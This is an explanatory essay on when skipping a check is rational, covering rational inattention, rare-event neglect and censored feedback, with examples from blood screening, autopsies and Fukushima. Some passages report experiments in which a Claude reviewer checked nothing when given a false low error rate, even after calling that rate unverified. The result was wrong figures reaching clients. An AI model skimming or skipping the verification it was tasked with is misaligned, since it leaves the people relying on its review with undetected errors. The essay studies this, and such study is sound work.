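# When skipping a check is rational, and how to keep checks for rare events in use

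## What a check is worth and when skipping it pays

A check is an act that can reveal a fault before someone approves an item or takes an action. Proofreading a contract and testing donated blood for a virus are both checks. Every check takes time, effort or money but helps only when something is wrong, so anyone who rarely meets a fault has a reason to stop checking. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to work out when that reason is good enough.

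An inspector at the end of a production line must pass or stop each item. Testing an item costs the inspector 1 (the check cost, c), in minutes, dollars or whatever unit suits the case. A faulty item that gets through does damage worth 100 (the loss, L). Stopping a sound item, which is then needlessly reworked or thrown away, costs 10 (the cost of a needless stop, K). The base rate, p, is the share of items that are faulty before anyone checks.

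Suppose the inspector would pass the item if there were no test. The test finds a fault that is there with probability d, the detection rate, and raises a false alarm on a sound item with probability f. With probability pd the item is faulty and the test catches it, which saves L. With probability (1 − p)f the item is sound and the test flags it anyway, which costs K. The inspector pays c in every case. So, per item:

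value of a check = pdL − (1 − p)fK − c

Medical researchers use almost the same formula to judge prediction models. *Intercontinental validation of a clinical prediction model*, a study of deaths after hip fracture, computes a "net benefit" that equals the formula without the cost of the check, divided by L.

Setting the value to zero and solving for p gives the base rate at which a check just pays for itself:

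break-even rate = (c + fK) / (dL + fK)

For a perfect check, the break-even rate simplifies to c/L, or 0.01. An inspector should therefore test if they think one item in 50 is faulty, but not if they think one in 200 is. If the test catches only 80% of faults and flags 5% of sound items, the break-even rate rises to about 0.019. Missed faults alone would raise it only to 0.0125. False alarms account for more of the increase because, at low fault rates, nearly every item is sound and could trigger one.

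| Base rate | Value of a perfect check | Value when d = 0.8, f = 0.05 | Share of alarms that are genuine (d = 0.8, f = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 2.5 | 46% |
| 2% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 25% |
| 1% | 0 | −0.7 | 14% |
| 0.1% | −0.9 | −1.4 | 2% |

AI systems can follow this rule quite closely when given the numbers. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a Claude model reviewed short financial briefs drafted by another model. Each brief contained nine figures, which the reviewer could look up in company filings. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600, so checking all nine figures (27 minutes) saved time on average once more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer that the true error rate was 2%, three in four reviews checked nothing. At 5%, about half checked all nine figures, and from 10% upward, all of them did.

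Knowing the base rate is harder than calculating whether a check is worthwhile. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small language model a puzzle with three boxes and one prize. Looking inside a box shrinks the reward, and guessing risks losing it. The model followed the best possible policy 94% of the time when the prompt stated each box's probability, and 23% when it did not. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because nobody can find the best policy without the probabilities. Still, the 94% shows that the model could do the arithmetic.

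### Checks that cannot change the decision

A test result has value only if it might change what the inspector does. If the item will go out whatever the test shows, the test costs 1 and has no benefit. By the same reasoning, declining a check is sensible only if the check has a cost. Wheeler describes the principle, named after the statistician I. J. Good, that a rational agent never turns down free information, because at worst the agent ends up where it started. Wheeler argues that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost.

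So far the inspector has passed items by default, but when faults are common enough, stopping everything is the better default. Passing everything loses 100 for each faulty item and stopping everything loses 10 for each sound one, so the two policies do equally well when 10/110 of items, about 9%, are faulty. Above that rate, the test is useful for identifying sound items that would otherwise be stopped. A perfect test is worth using until 90% of items are faulty. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), on verifying the answers of AI models, proves more generally that a costly check is optimal only between two probability thresholds, and that outside them the best policy is to accept or reject without it.

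The imperfect test is useful over a much narrower range of base rates, from 1.9% to about 29%. If half of all items are faulty, an item that the test clears still has a 17% chance of being faulty, well above the 9% threshold, so the inspector should stop it anyway. If the base rate is 0.5%, an item that sets off the alarm has only a 7% chance of being faulty, so the inspector does better to pass it despite the alarm.

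Doctors have used these thresholds for decades. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), gives figures for a rapid tuberculosis test in hospital patients with HIV, based on clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases. The test becomes useful at an 8.2% chance of disease for stable patients and at 0.08% for unstable ones. The threshold is about a hundred times lower for unstable patients because missing the disease is much worse in someone already very ill.

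Those figures set c, the cost of the test, to zero. In the running case, that would reduce the lower threshold from 1.9% to 0.6%. De Rooij and colleagues point out that an expensive or harmful test may not be worth using even when its result could change the treatment. They also report that most physicians said they would not treat below a 20% to 50% chance of tuberculosis, while the threshold calculated from expected utility was 2% to 3%. Some of that gap may be error, and some may arise because physicians mind causing harm more than allowing it, which the calculation leaves out.

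### When the base rate falls

The test is the same in every row of the table, so the change in items alone is enough to turn a good check into a waste.

In 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for all American blood donations to be screened for the Zika virus, during an epidemic that was causing severe birth defects. According to CIDRAP's *Study: Zika blood donation screening costly, finds few cases*, a Red Cross team found nine positives among 4.3 million donations over 15 months. The screening cost about $42 million. One of the nine donors had received an experimental vaccine, and the other eight had been infected by mosquitoes. That works out to $5.3 million for each mosquito-borne infection, so the screening was worth its cost only if an infected donation would on average have done at least that much harm.

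Stanford Engineering's *Should the United States keep screening all blood donations for Zika?* reports that tests had found no positive donation since March 2018, while blood centers kept spending roughly $80 million a year on screening. Based on a model from Margaret Brandeau's laboratory at Stanford, it was more than 99% certain that the country should expect fewer than one serious complication every thousand years without screening. The CDC says the requirement ended in May 2021. The FDA's stated reason was that Zika was no longer common enough to affect the donor population.

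The three-year wait may have been justified. In a 2018 commentary summarized by CIDRAP, experts at Johns Hopkins warned that nobody had fully characterized the risks and that public trust in the blood supply was at stake. Mosquito-borne diseases can also return quickly, but surveillance models can monitor the risk of new outbreaks, and blood centers can resume targeted testing if needed. Many agents that stop checking have no other way to learn that a risk has returned.

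### Locally rational skipping

Skipping a check is *locally rational* when it is the agent's best choice for the item at hand, given the agent's current beliefs and the costs that fall on the agent. Skipping meets this definition if the formula is negative when calculated with the agent's own estimates of p, d and f and the agent's own c, L and K. At zero, checking and skipping are equally good for the agent.

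The word "local" comes from research on accidents. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook build on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people choose sensibly within the limits of what they know and can attend to. They call this rationality local because they judge it by how things look from inside the situation rather than by an external model or procedure. They wanted to explain how competent people come to do things that later look plainly wrong. The definition above is stricter than theirs because it also requires the agent to get the calculation right.

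In one arm of Lijo's experiment, the reviewer's instructions gave the drafter's error rate as 3% when it was 30%. Since 3% is below the break-even rate of 4.5%, skipping the check was rational given the stated rate, and in 29 of 40 reviews the reviewer looked up nothing. Wrong figures reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Skipping the lookups saved 21 minutes a draft but led to an expected loss of 135 minutes. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

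Skipping a check can be rational for the agent without being best overall, for four reasons. First, the agent's beliefs may be wrong, as that reviewer's were. Second, the agent may lose what the check would have taught it, which matters most under censored feedback, where it learns whether an item was faulty only if it checks. Third, the loss may fall on others. An inspector who bears only 5 of the 100 has a break-even rate of 20%. For this reason, *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives separate utilities to the institution and the worker who verifies AI output. Fourth, the people whose work the agent checks may respond to being checked, so a check that never catches anyone may still be deterring them.

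### Forgetting, skimming and cheating

An inspector who forgets the test has not decided whether it is worth doing. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls this a lapse and notes that lapses are common in familiar, highly practiced tasks. HSE says training cannot eliminate lapses, but better design can make them less likely. Changing the incentives or the inspector's beliefs would do little for someone who lost their place in the procedure.

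Instead of skipping a check, an inspector can run it with less effort and a lower d. The motive can be the same as for skipping. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a proposed code change as a cost-benefit decision, and a rational one even for a careful reviewer when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Skimming is harder for others to spot than skipping, because a skimmed item and a well-inspected one can carry the same signature.

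HSE defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure, and says that violations are rarely malicious and usually come from wanting to get the job done efficiently. An inspector who skips a required test because faults seem rare is committing a violation, even though skipping it may be locally rational. Evidence that faults are common would change this inspector's mind, but it would make no difference to one who takes a bribe to pass a batch they already know is bad.

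### Ten thousand clean checks, and a loss nobody can estimate

If an event fails to occur in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For a check that has found nothing in 10,000 uses, that limit is 0.03%, far under the 1% at which a perfect check breaks even. About 300 clean uses would have been enough to show that the rate was below 1%. Lijo applies the same rule to the AI drafts. Checking 140 briefs and finding no errors put the error rate below 2.1%, which was low enough to make further checks unnecessary because the reviewer's break-even rate was 4.5%.

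After 10,000 empty results, dropping the check as it stands is locally rational, whether faults are rare or the check cannot detect them. The benefit of a check depends on the product pd, the share of items on which it finds a fault, and the empty results limit that product directly. The finds are worth at most 0.0003 × 100 = 0.03 per use, against a cost of 1. The inspector still cannot conclude that the items are sound, because a dead sensor also finds nothing. Only a test of the check itself can settle whether it works, and if it doesn't, the right response may be to buy a better one. The calculation also assumes that the next items will resemble the last 10,000, which may be false if people were behaving well because they expected the check.

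The other hard case is a fault so costly that nobody can put a number on L. The way around this is to solve for L and leave the judgment to whoever knows the stakes:

break-even loss = (c + (1 − p)fK) / (pd)

With a perfect check and one faulty item in 10,000, checking breaks even when a missed fault costs 10,000 times as much as a check. The inspector only has to judge whether a fault would cost more than that, not exactly how much. Lijo takes the same approach to AI tools, reporting how costly a wrong answer must be to change the decision instead of assuming a cost. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly worked faster and gave more wrong answers. By Lijo's calculation, the tool was worth using only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. There is reason to doubt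 that it would, even without an exact figure for the harm of bad advice.

This works less well when p is unknown too, as it usually is for a disaster that has never happened. Ten thousand clean uses show that a perfect check is not worth doing if the loss is below about 3,300. For larger losses, the record doesn't settle the question, and p has to be estimated another way, such as by an engineering analysis of how the fault could arise. Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because any check with any chance of finding the fault would then be worth unlimited effort, and the inspector could not choose between two checks competing for the same hour. An agent that can bound neither p nor L has no locally rational answer, so it makes more sense for whoever would bear the loss to decide, and to make the check mandatory if they want it done.

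## Rational inattention: choosing how closely to look

So far the inspector has only had to decide whether to run a single test with a fixed price and a fixed detection rate. In many checks, the agent also chooses how closely to look, and so chooses the detection rate. Someone reviewing a contract can read every clause twice, skim the whole thing or glance at the signature page, and each option takes a different amount of time and catches a different share of the faults. An agent that seldom encounters a fault can let the detection rate fall a long way without ever deciding to stop checking.

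In the theory of rational inattention, an agent decides how much information to take in, and about what, by weighing the better decisions it would make against the effort of attention. The economist Christopher Sims introduced the theory in papers of 1998 and 2003. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay worked out the case relevant to checks, in which the agent must pick one of a few actions, such as passing an item or stopping it. Their agent can examine the item in any way. It can study one feature closely and ignore the rest, or accept many mistakes of one kind to avoid a few of another. The effort depends only on how much the agent's uncertainty falls.

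### What attention costs

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is the average surprise of finding out the answer. Learning that something very likely has happened is hardly a surprise, and learning that something unlikely has happened is a big one. For an item that is faulty with probability p:

entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

An item that is equally likely to be faulty or sound has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible with two outcomes. If only 1% of items are faulty, the entropy is 0.056, because the inspector is already nearly sure that the item is sound.

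Matějka and McKay motivate the measure with yes-or-no questions. If an agent learns by asking such questions, each of which takes effort, entropy is proportional to the average number it needs. An item that is equally likely to be faulty or sound takes one question. If only one item in 100 is faulty, an inspector who can ask anything, and who chooses the best possible questions, needs an average of about 0.08 per item, because one question can cover a whole batch. For example, "Is there a fault among these 69?" is about equally likely to get a yes or a no.

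The Shannon cost, named after Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, puts a price λ on each unit of uncertainty removed:

cost of attention = λ × (entropy before looking − average entropy after looking)

With λ set to 20 and a base rate of 1%, certainty about an item costs 1.12. This is close to the fixed cost of 1 for a perfect check, which makes the running case easy to compare with the previous section.

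### When the agent stops looking

Matějka and McKay show that the agent's problem reduces to choosing s, the share of all items that it stops. This choice determines the best way of looking. In the running case, the agent stops a faulty item with probability s / (s + (1 − s)e^(−L/λ)), and a sound one with the smaller probability se^(−K/λ) / (se^(−K/λ) + 1 − s).

To find where looking begins to pay, start from an agent that passes everything, so that s is zero, and raise s slightly. The agent gains from the faulty items it now stops and loses from the sound ones, and it comes out ahead if

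p(e^(L/λ) − 1) > (1 − p)(1 − e^(−K/λ))

Solving for p gives the base rate below which the agent does not look at all:

attention threshold = (1 − e^(−K/λ)) / (e^(L/λ) − e^(−K/λ))

With L = 100, K = 10 and λ = 20, the lower limit is 0.393 / 147.8, or about 0.0027. An inspector who believes that fewer than one item in 376 is faulty passes every item without checking. An inspector who believes that more than 39.5% are faulty stops every item without checking.

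The threshold of 0.27% is well below 1%, the break-even rate for a perfect check at a fixed cost of 1. This is partly because the Shannon cost of certainty falls as faults get rarer, from 4.0 at a base rate of 5% to 1.1 at 1% and 0.16 at 0.1%. But the benefit of certainty falls slightly faster, so an inspector who had to choose between certainty and no check would stop checking below about 1.8%. The threshold is lower than that because the inspector can also take a partial look, which costs little and still catches some faults.

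The two formulas also respond very differently to the loss from a missed fault. When a check has a fixed cost, doubling the loss halves the break-even rate. The attention threshold depends exponentially on the loss, so doubling the loss to 200 lowers the threshold from one item in 376 to about one in 56,000. Doubling the price of attention, λ, to 40 raises the threshold sevenfold, to 1.9%. As λ grows further, the threshold approaches 9%, the rate at which passing everything and stopping everything are equally bad.

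### Why rarer faults are more likely to get through

The attention threshold also determines when the inspector stops examining an item. Suppose a first glance turns up nothing and the chance of a fault drops from 2% to 0.5%. That is still above the 0.27% threshold, so looking a little longer is worthwhile. Once the chance falls to 0.27%, the inspector passes the item, as they would a new item with the same chance of a fault.

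So while the inspector is still looking, 0.27% of passed items and 39.5% of stopped items are faulty, whatever the base rate. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, call this property "locally invariant posteriors". A change in the base rate alters how often the inspector reaches each of the two beliefs about an item, but not the beliefs themselves.

The share of faults that get through follows from those two numbers. Writing t for the threshold and u for the upper limit:

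share of faults missed = (t/p) × (u − p)/(u − t)

| Base rate | Faults per 1,000 items | Missed per 1,000 items | Share of faults missed | Attention cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.3 | 5% | 2.03 |
| 2% | 20 | 2.5 | 13% | 1.02 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.6 | 26% | 0.51 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.6 | 53% | 0.18 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 2.7 | 89% | 0.03 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 0 |

Between 5% and 0.3%, the number of faults reaching customers hardly moves, and if anything it creeps up. A manager who judged the inspection by customers' complaints would see nothing wrong, even though the inspector has gone from catching 95% of faults to catching 11%. (People searching for rare targets in laboratories also miss a larger share of them, possibly for other reasons.)

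This is reasonable by the agent's own standards, because trying harder would gain it almost nothing. At a base rate of 0.5%, passing everything would lead to an average loss of 0.50 per item. The best possible inspection reduces that to 0.48, counting missed faults, needless stops and attention.

An inspector who doesn't notice a rise in the base rate will miss too many faults. One whose way of looking suits a rate of 0.5% catches 47% of faults. If the rate jumps to 5%, about 26 faults per 1,000 items get through until the inspector adjusts, compared with 2.3 for an inspector who knows the new rate.

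### Preparing for events that may never come

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, model people who must decide today what they will do tomorrow, both in normal times and in a rare event that would leave no time to think. These people have a fixed amount of attention, measured in bits (one bit settles one fifty-fifty question), and must divide it between the two plans. Each bit given to a plan cuts that plan's average squared error to a quarter of what it was.

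The best division of attention equalizes the expected losses from bad decisions in normal times and in the rare event, after weighting each by its probability. If the rare event is a thousand times less likely than normal times, the average loss from mistakes in it will be a thousand times as large. This remains true when a given mistake does more damage in the emergency, because people then give the emergency more attention, but only until the weighted losses are equal again. Good performance in normal times is therefore poor evidence about performance in a crisis.

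The inspector's losses follow nearly the same pattern. Losses from missed faults are 0.23 per item on a production line with a 5% base rate and 0.26 on one with a 0.5% base rate, or about 5 and 53 per fault.

If an event is unlikely enough, the best amount of attention to give it is zero. When the stakes and the initial uncertainty are the same in normal times and in the rare event, someone with three bits of attention to allocate makes no plan for an event less than 1/64 as likely as normal times. In the model's numerical examples, planning for normal times helps little in the rare event unless the right actions in the two situations are strongly correlated.

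A planner who cared about these people's welfare and faced the same limits on attention would divide attention the same way, so neglecting rare events can be efficient. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that this changes under limited liability, meaning a cap on how much a decision-maker can lose. People are already less prepared for the rare event, so their mistakes there are larger and more likely to hit the cap. Because they don't bear losses beyond the cap, it weakens their incentive to prepare for the rare event more than their incentive to prepare for normal times. This result holds as long as the cap is not too low. If society bears the rest of the loss, they prepare too little.

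A cap also has a large effect on the inspector. If the inspector's own loss from a missed fault is capped at 50 instead of 100, the attention threshold rises from 0.27% to 3.4%, while the break-even rate for a fixed-price check would rise only from 1% to 2%.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply their model to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. After an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, workers had to vent a reactor to prevent an explosion. The emergency manual had no instructions for venting without electricity, so they improvised through the night. The reactor building exploded the next afternoon. The event was improbable but conceivable. An earthquake in 869 had sent a tsunami more than two miles inland in the same region, and someone raised it at a 2009 safety meeting that several officials of Tepco, the plant's owner, attended. In the published version, *Lack of preparation for rare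 events* (2018), Maćkowiak and Wiederholt call people caught out in this way "consciously unprepared".

The blank page in the manual is consistent with the model, but also with simple oversight. An operator who never thought of the case would leave the same gap as one who judged it too unlikely to plan for. The 2009 meeting is some evidence against oversight, but it doesn't show that anyone weighed the cost of planning.

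A quiet period makes the neglect worse. In another of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's examples, people correctly believe at first that an event has a 1% chance of occurring in each period. After a hundred periods without it, they have sensibly lowered their estimate to 0.5%. When the event happens, their estimate immediately doubles and their attention quickly returns. For the inspector in the table, a fall from 1% to 0.5% would double the share of faults missed.

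Sundaresan (2022), in *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, models what happens after an ignored event occurs. The agent puts effort into learning in advance what each possible event would lead to. An investor, for example, might study what markets tend to do after a crash. The agent ignores events that are unlikely enough, so when one occurs, the agent becomes more uncertain. Many outcomes now seem possible and none seems likely, which makes it hard to prepare well for any of them, and the uncertainty lasts. The agent puts more total effort into preparation but spreads it too thinly to help much. Sundaresan offers this as an explanation for why measures of financial uncertainty jump after shocks and stay high for weeks or months.

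The result depends on Sundaresan's assumption that preparing for an event costs the same however unlikely the event is. Under the standard Shannon cost, the cost of preparing would fall in proportion to the event's probability, as the expected benefit does. The agent would then prepare equally well for every event, and would be no more uncertain after a rare event than after a common one.

### Does looking get cheaper when the answer seems obvious?

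That difference points to the main objection to the Shannon cost, which is that it falls for the same test as the agent becomes surer of the result beforehand, whereas a real laboratory charges the same for a sample from someone who is probably healthy. The imperfect test from the previous section catches 80% of faults and flags 5% of sound items. With λ at 20, its Shannon cost is 1.66 at a base rate of 5%, 0.37 at 1% and 0.04 at 0.1%.

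In *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, Engh (2025) identifies a related problem. The standard cost depends on how much the agent's final message reveals, not on how much work went into it. A verdict of "pass" on an item that was almost certainly sound reveals little, so its cost is low by this measure even if it took an afternoon to reach.

*Experimental Cost of Information* shows that, in many cases of interest, information costs that depend on the agent's beliefs are inconsistent with a model in which the agent pays for the tests it runs. This is a particular problem in games, where beliefs depend on what other people choose to do. An inspector is in such a game when suppliers adjust their quality to the inspection they expect.

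The objection matters more for some kinds of check than for others. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, distinguish processing information, as a newspaper's readers do, from producing it, as the newspaper does. Sims set out to model the readers. An inspector who scans a tray of parts, or a reviewer who skims a report, is like those readers and may well put less effort into something that looks fine. An inspector who has to cut a part open is producing information, and the cut takes the same time whatever the inspector expects to find.

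For producing information, Pomatto and colleagues propose a cost that depends only on the test. They assume that two independent tests cost the sum of their separate costs, and that a test which works half the time, and otherwise yields nothing, costs half as much as one that always works. With some technical conditions, these assumptions nearly settle the formula. For a test with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, and with both kinds of evidence equally hard to produce, it is

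cost of a test = β(d − f) × ln[d(1 − f) / (f(1 − d))]

where β sets the price. The base rate does not appear.

Suppose a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and the agent watches flips to learn which side. Under the Shannon cost, watching infinitely many flips costs only about 3.6 times as much as watching one, because the first few flips remove most of the uncertainty. Under the alternative, watching a hundred flips costs a hundred times as much as watching one.

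In the running case, if β is set so that the imperfect test costs 1, an inspector who can choose any d and f stops looking when the base rate falls below about 1.3%, roughly five times the Shannon threshold. Doubling the loss halves this threshold to about 0.7%, much as it would for a fixed-cost check. The inspector misses 9% of faults at a base rate of 5%, 42% at 2%, and all of them below 1.3%. The 0.27% threshold and its extreme sensitivity to the stakes therefore depend on the Shannon cost. The share of faults missed rises as faults become rarer under both cost functions, but more steeply under this one.

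The alternative assigns an infinite cost to certainty. That is reasonable for polling or estimating a coin's bias, where some doubt always remains, but it poorly describes a box that the inspector can simply open. Pomatto and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption of constant marginal cost may not suit cases with large fixed costs, such as setting up a machine before the first test.

### What people do in the laboratory

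Dean and Neligh tested the theory on students in New York. They showed the students screens of 100 red and blue balls and paid them for making the correct choice based on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. Few did, which means most mistakes came from reluctance to count.

The first experiment tested whether people adjust their attention. The 28 subjects could take a safe payment or a gamble that paid slightly more when there were 51 red balls and less when there were 49. With little at stake, most took the safe payment without looking hard. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid a lot in the 49-ball case and nothing in the other. This made counting worthwhile, and subjects who counted sometimes found that the original gamble was the best choice. When there were 51 red balls, subjects chose that gamble 56% of the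 time, up from 28%. If their attention had been fixed, adding an option could not have made the original gamble more popular.

In the second experiment, 52 subjects had to tell 49 red balls from 51 for rewards of 5 to 95 points toward a prize. Four in five behaved consistently with rational inattention under some cost of information, but the Shannon cost fit the data much less well. Average accuracy rose only from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. A Shannon cost that fits the 75% implies 51% accuracy at the lowest reward, barely better than guessing, and one that fits the 67% implies near-perfect accuracy at the highest.

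Averaging over people with different costs could produce some of this gap, so Dean and Neligh also compared each subject's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy responded to reward significantly more slowly than the Shannon cost predicts, and in 8 it responded faster. If inspectors are like these students, doubling the loss from a missed fault would make them look only modestly harder, and would lower their threshold by far less than the 150-fold the Shannon formula implies.

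The Shannon cost also ignores how alike two things look. Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, gives the example of a screen with 40, 49, 51 or 60 red balls, where the payoff depends only on which color is in the majority. The Shannon cost predicts as many mistakes with 40 red balls as with 49, but Dean and Neligh's subjects made more mistakes when the numbers were close. An inspector therefore cannot use a single attention threshold for both a missing bolt and a hairline crack. Faulty items that look sound take more attention to find, and an agent saving effort will tend to let those through first. In the published version of the study, Dean and Neligh (2023) conclude that the data are best fit by a more general cost function, which allows a more flexible response to rewards and makes some states harder to tell apart than others.

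The experiment closest to the inspector's problem varied the base rate. Fifty-four subjects had to judge whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, in some rounds with even odds and in others with one answer 60%, 75% or 85% likely in advance. The theory predicts that someone who is right 70% of the time when choosing that answer at even odds should stop looking and pick it every time once its prior probability passes 70%. At 75%, 46% of the subjects who clearly should have stopped looking did so, compared with 10% of those who clearly should have continued. The pattern was similar at the other two levels. Subjects stopped looking roughly when the theory predicted, but more than half of those with no reason to look still chose the unlikely answer occasionally.

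When the base rate changed, the chance of being right after each choice stayed about the same among subjects who should still have been looking, as the theory predicts, and only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference. This gives some support to the prediction that the share of faults among passed items stays constant, but the groups were so small that moderate differences could have been missed. The rarer answer was also always at least 15% likely, more than fifty times the fault rate at which the inspector in the running case stops looking.

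## Learning only from the checks that are made

So far the inspector has known the base rate, or at least had a belief about it. In practice, inspectors often learn about the base rate mainly from their own checks. This feedback is censored, since a skipped check gives no result. A mistaken decision to stop checking is therefore hard to reverse, because the inspector no longer gets the evidence that would expose the mistake.

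The argument has four premises:

1. The agent pays for every check.
2. It learns about faults only by checking.
3. The loss from a missed fault seldom reaches it.
4. It is free to skip.

If all four conditions hold, an agent can permanently stop checking even where checking is worthwhile. The burden of checking gives it a reason to stop, and nothing prevents it from doing so. Once it has stopped, it will not learn from a check or a loss that stopping was a mistake.

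Hospital autopsies come close to meeting all four premises. An autopsy can show that doctors missed the disease that killed a patient. *Closing the gap* reports that in the first half of the twentieth century, major academic hospitals autopsied more than half of the patients who died there, and that most institutions now autopsy fewer than 5%. Autopsies are expensive, many of the errors they reveal would otherwise stay hidden, and the harm from repeating an error falls on later patients. According to *The evolution of postmortem investigation*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, dropped its requirement for a minimum number of autopsies in 1971.

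A large analysis by Goldman and colleagues found no fall in the disagreements between doctors' diagnoses and autopsy findings. This counts against the explanation that autopsies declined because better diagnosis had made them less necessary. People were already giving that explanation in 1983, as *Can low autopsy rates be increased?* recounts. *Closing the gap* puts major disagreements at 20% to 30% of autopsies, with little change over time. The rate among all deaths could be lower, because doctors may ask for an autopsy when they are unsure of the diagnosis. Outsiders can't measure that rate directly, since they too see results only for the deaths that were autopsied.

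### Cases where a premise fails

Suppose the packing line weighs every item anyway, and faulty items are always lighter. The check then takes no extra effort, so by Good's principle the inspector never has a reason to ignore the reading, however long ago the last fault was.

Faults may also be discovered without a check. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives the example of a card company that can find out immediately whether a payment is fraudulent only by investigating it. But cardholders often notice a strange charge later and complain. If every victim complained, the company would learn as much by letting all payments through as by investigating them all, though more slowly and at greater expense.

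Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, prove a general version of this point for "greedy" learners, which always take the action that looks best and never experiment. Such a learner succeeds in the long run only if knowing the average reward of any inferior action is enough to show that it is inferior. Passing everything meets this condition when missed faults come to light, because the base rate can be inferred from the average loss. When missed faults stay hidden, passing everything gives the same observations at a base rate of 2% as at 0.5%. The paper calls a false picture that the observations can't rule out in this way a "decoy", and shows that a greedy learner has some chance of settling on it forever.

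They also find that greedy learners can do well when cases vary enough. If some items arrive dented and dented items are often faulty, the inspector will keep checking the dented ones because those checks are worthwhile in themselves. An inspector who knows how dented and undented items are related can also use the results to learn about the undented ones.

The third premise fails for a manufacturer that pays for repairs under warranty. With a base rate of 2%, passing 1,000 items unchecked leads to a bill of about 2,000, twice what checking them would have cost. The manufacturer can tell from the bill that something is wrong, even without knowing who passed which item. An inspector who counts every missed fault as a loss of 100 has the right incentive, but has no evidence to act on if no one reports the faults back.

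An agent is not free to skip a check that the law requires. In the United States, coroners and medical examiners have a legal duty to investigate deaths from accidents, homicide and other external causes. *The Changing Profile of Autopsied Deaths in the United States, 1972–2007* (Hoyert, 2011) reports that the share of all deaths followed by an autopsy fell from 19.3% to 8.5% over that period, but external causes accounted for nine of the ten most frequently autopsied causes of death. According to CDC figures reported by the Washington Times (2023), deaths from disease fell from 79% of autopsies in 1972 to 37% in 2020, while deaths from external causes rose from 19% to 60%.

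### Ninety-nine clean checks

Suppose an inspector starts by treating every base rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n checks that have found k faults, the inspector's estimate of the base rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The check is perfect, so checking the next item is worthwhile as long as the estimate is above 1%. After 98 checks with no faults, the estimate is exactly 1%. The inspector is then indifferent between checking and skipping, and checks once more. If that check also finds no fault, the estimate falls to 1/101, which is below 1%, and the inspector stops.

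Suppose the true base rate is 2%, twice the break-even rate. The chance that 99 checks in a row find nothing is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5%. Inspectors who have such a run stop checking, so they never learn that the rate is high enough to justify checking.

Others stop later. An inspector who has found one fault stops after the 199th check if they haven't found a second by then, and one who has found two stops after the 299th if they haven't found a third. In total, about 20% of inspectors eventually stop for good.

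| True base rate | Stop after 99 clean checks | Stop sooner or later | Loss per item from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 22% | 42% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 13.5% | 20% | 1 |
| 3% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 2 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 4 |

The mistake is most common when the fault rate is close to break-even, which is also where it does the least harm per item. When faults are very common, few people see a run of clean checks long enough to mislead them.

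These inspectors count the full loss of 100 as their own and calculate correctly from what they have seen, so skipping is locally rational for each of them when they stop checking.

### Looking further ahead

The inspector in this example considers only the next item, and so ignores what they could learn from a check about later ones. After 99 clean checks, one more check loses about 0.01 on average. But it has a 1 in 101 chance of finding a fault, which would raise the estimate to almost 2% and make each later check worth nearly 1. That chance justifies the check if at least two more items are coming.

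A forward-looking agent therefore checks for longer, but it can still stop wrongly. Suppose it gives each item 0.1% less weight than the one before, so that the whole future counts for as much as 1,000 items today. It stops after between about 180 and 250 clean checks. The lower figure assumes that the agent would check forever after finding a fault, and the higher one that a single fault would reveal the true base rate. If the true base rate is 2%, between 0.6% and 2.5% of these agents will see a clean run that long, and some others will stop later.

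Economists have known about this since Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how customers will respond to different prices. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers that pay out at unknown rates, and the player learns about a lever only by pulling it. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) explain in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* that even a seller who plans optimally over an endless but discounted future won't always settle on the better price, because with some probability the seller never identifies it. Rothschild called this "incomplete learning".

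Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that under general conditions an agent's beliefs eventually settle, though not always on the truth. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended Rothschild's result to bandits with more levers and other kinds of payout. These bandit results depend on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that learning is complete without it. An agent that discounts the future accepts a small risk of being wrong forever, because it values the distant future too little to make the extra checks needed to remove that risk.

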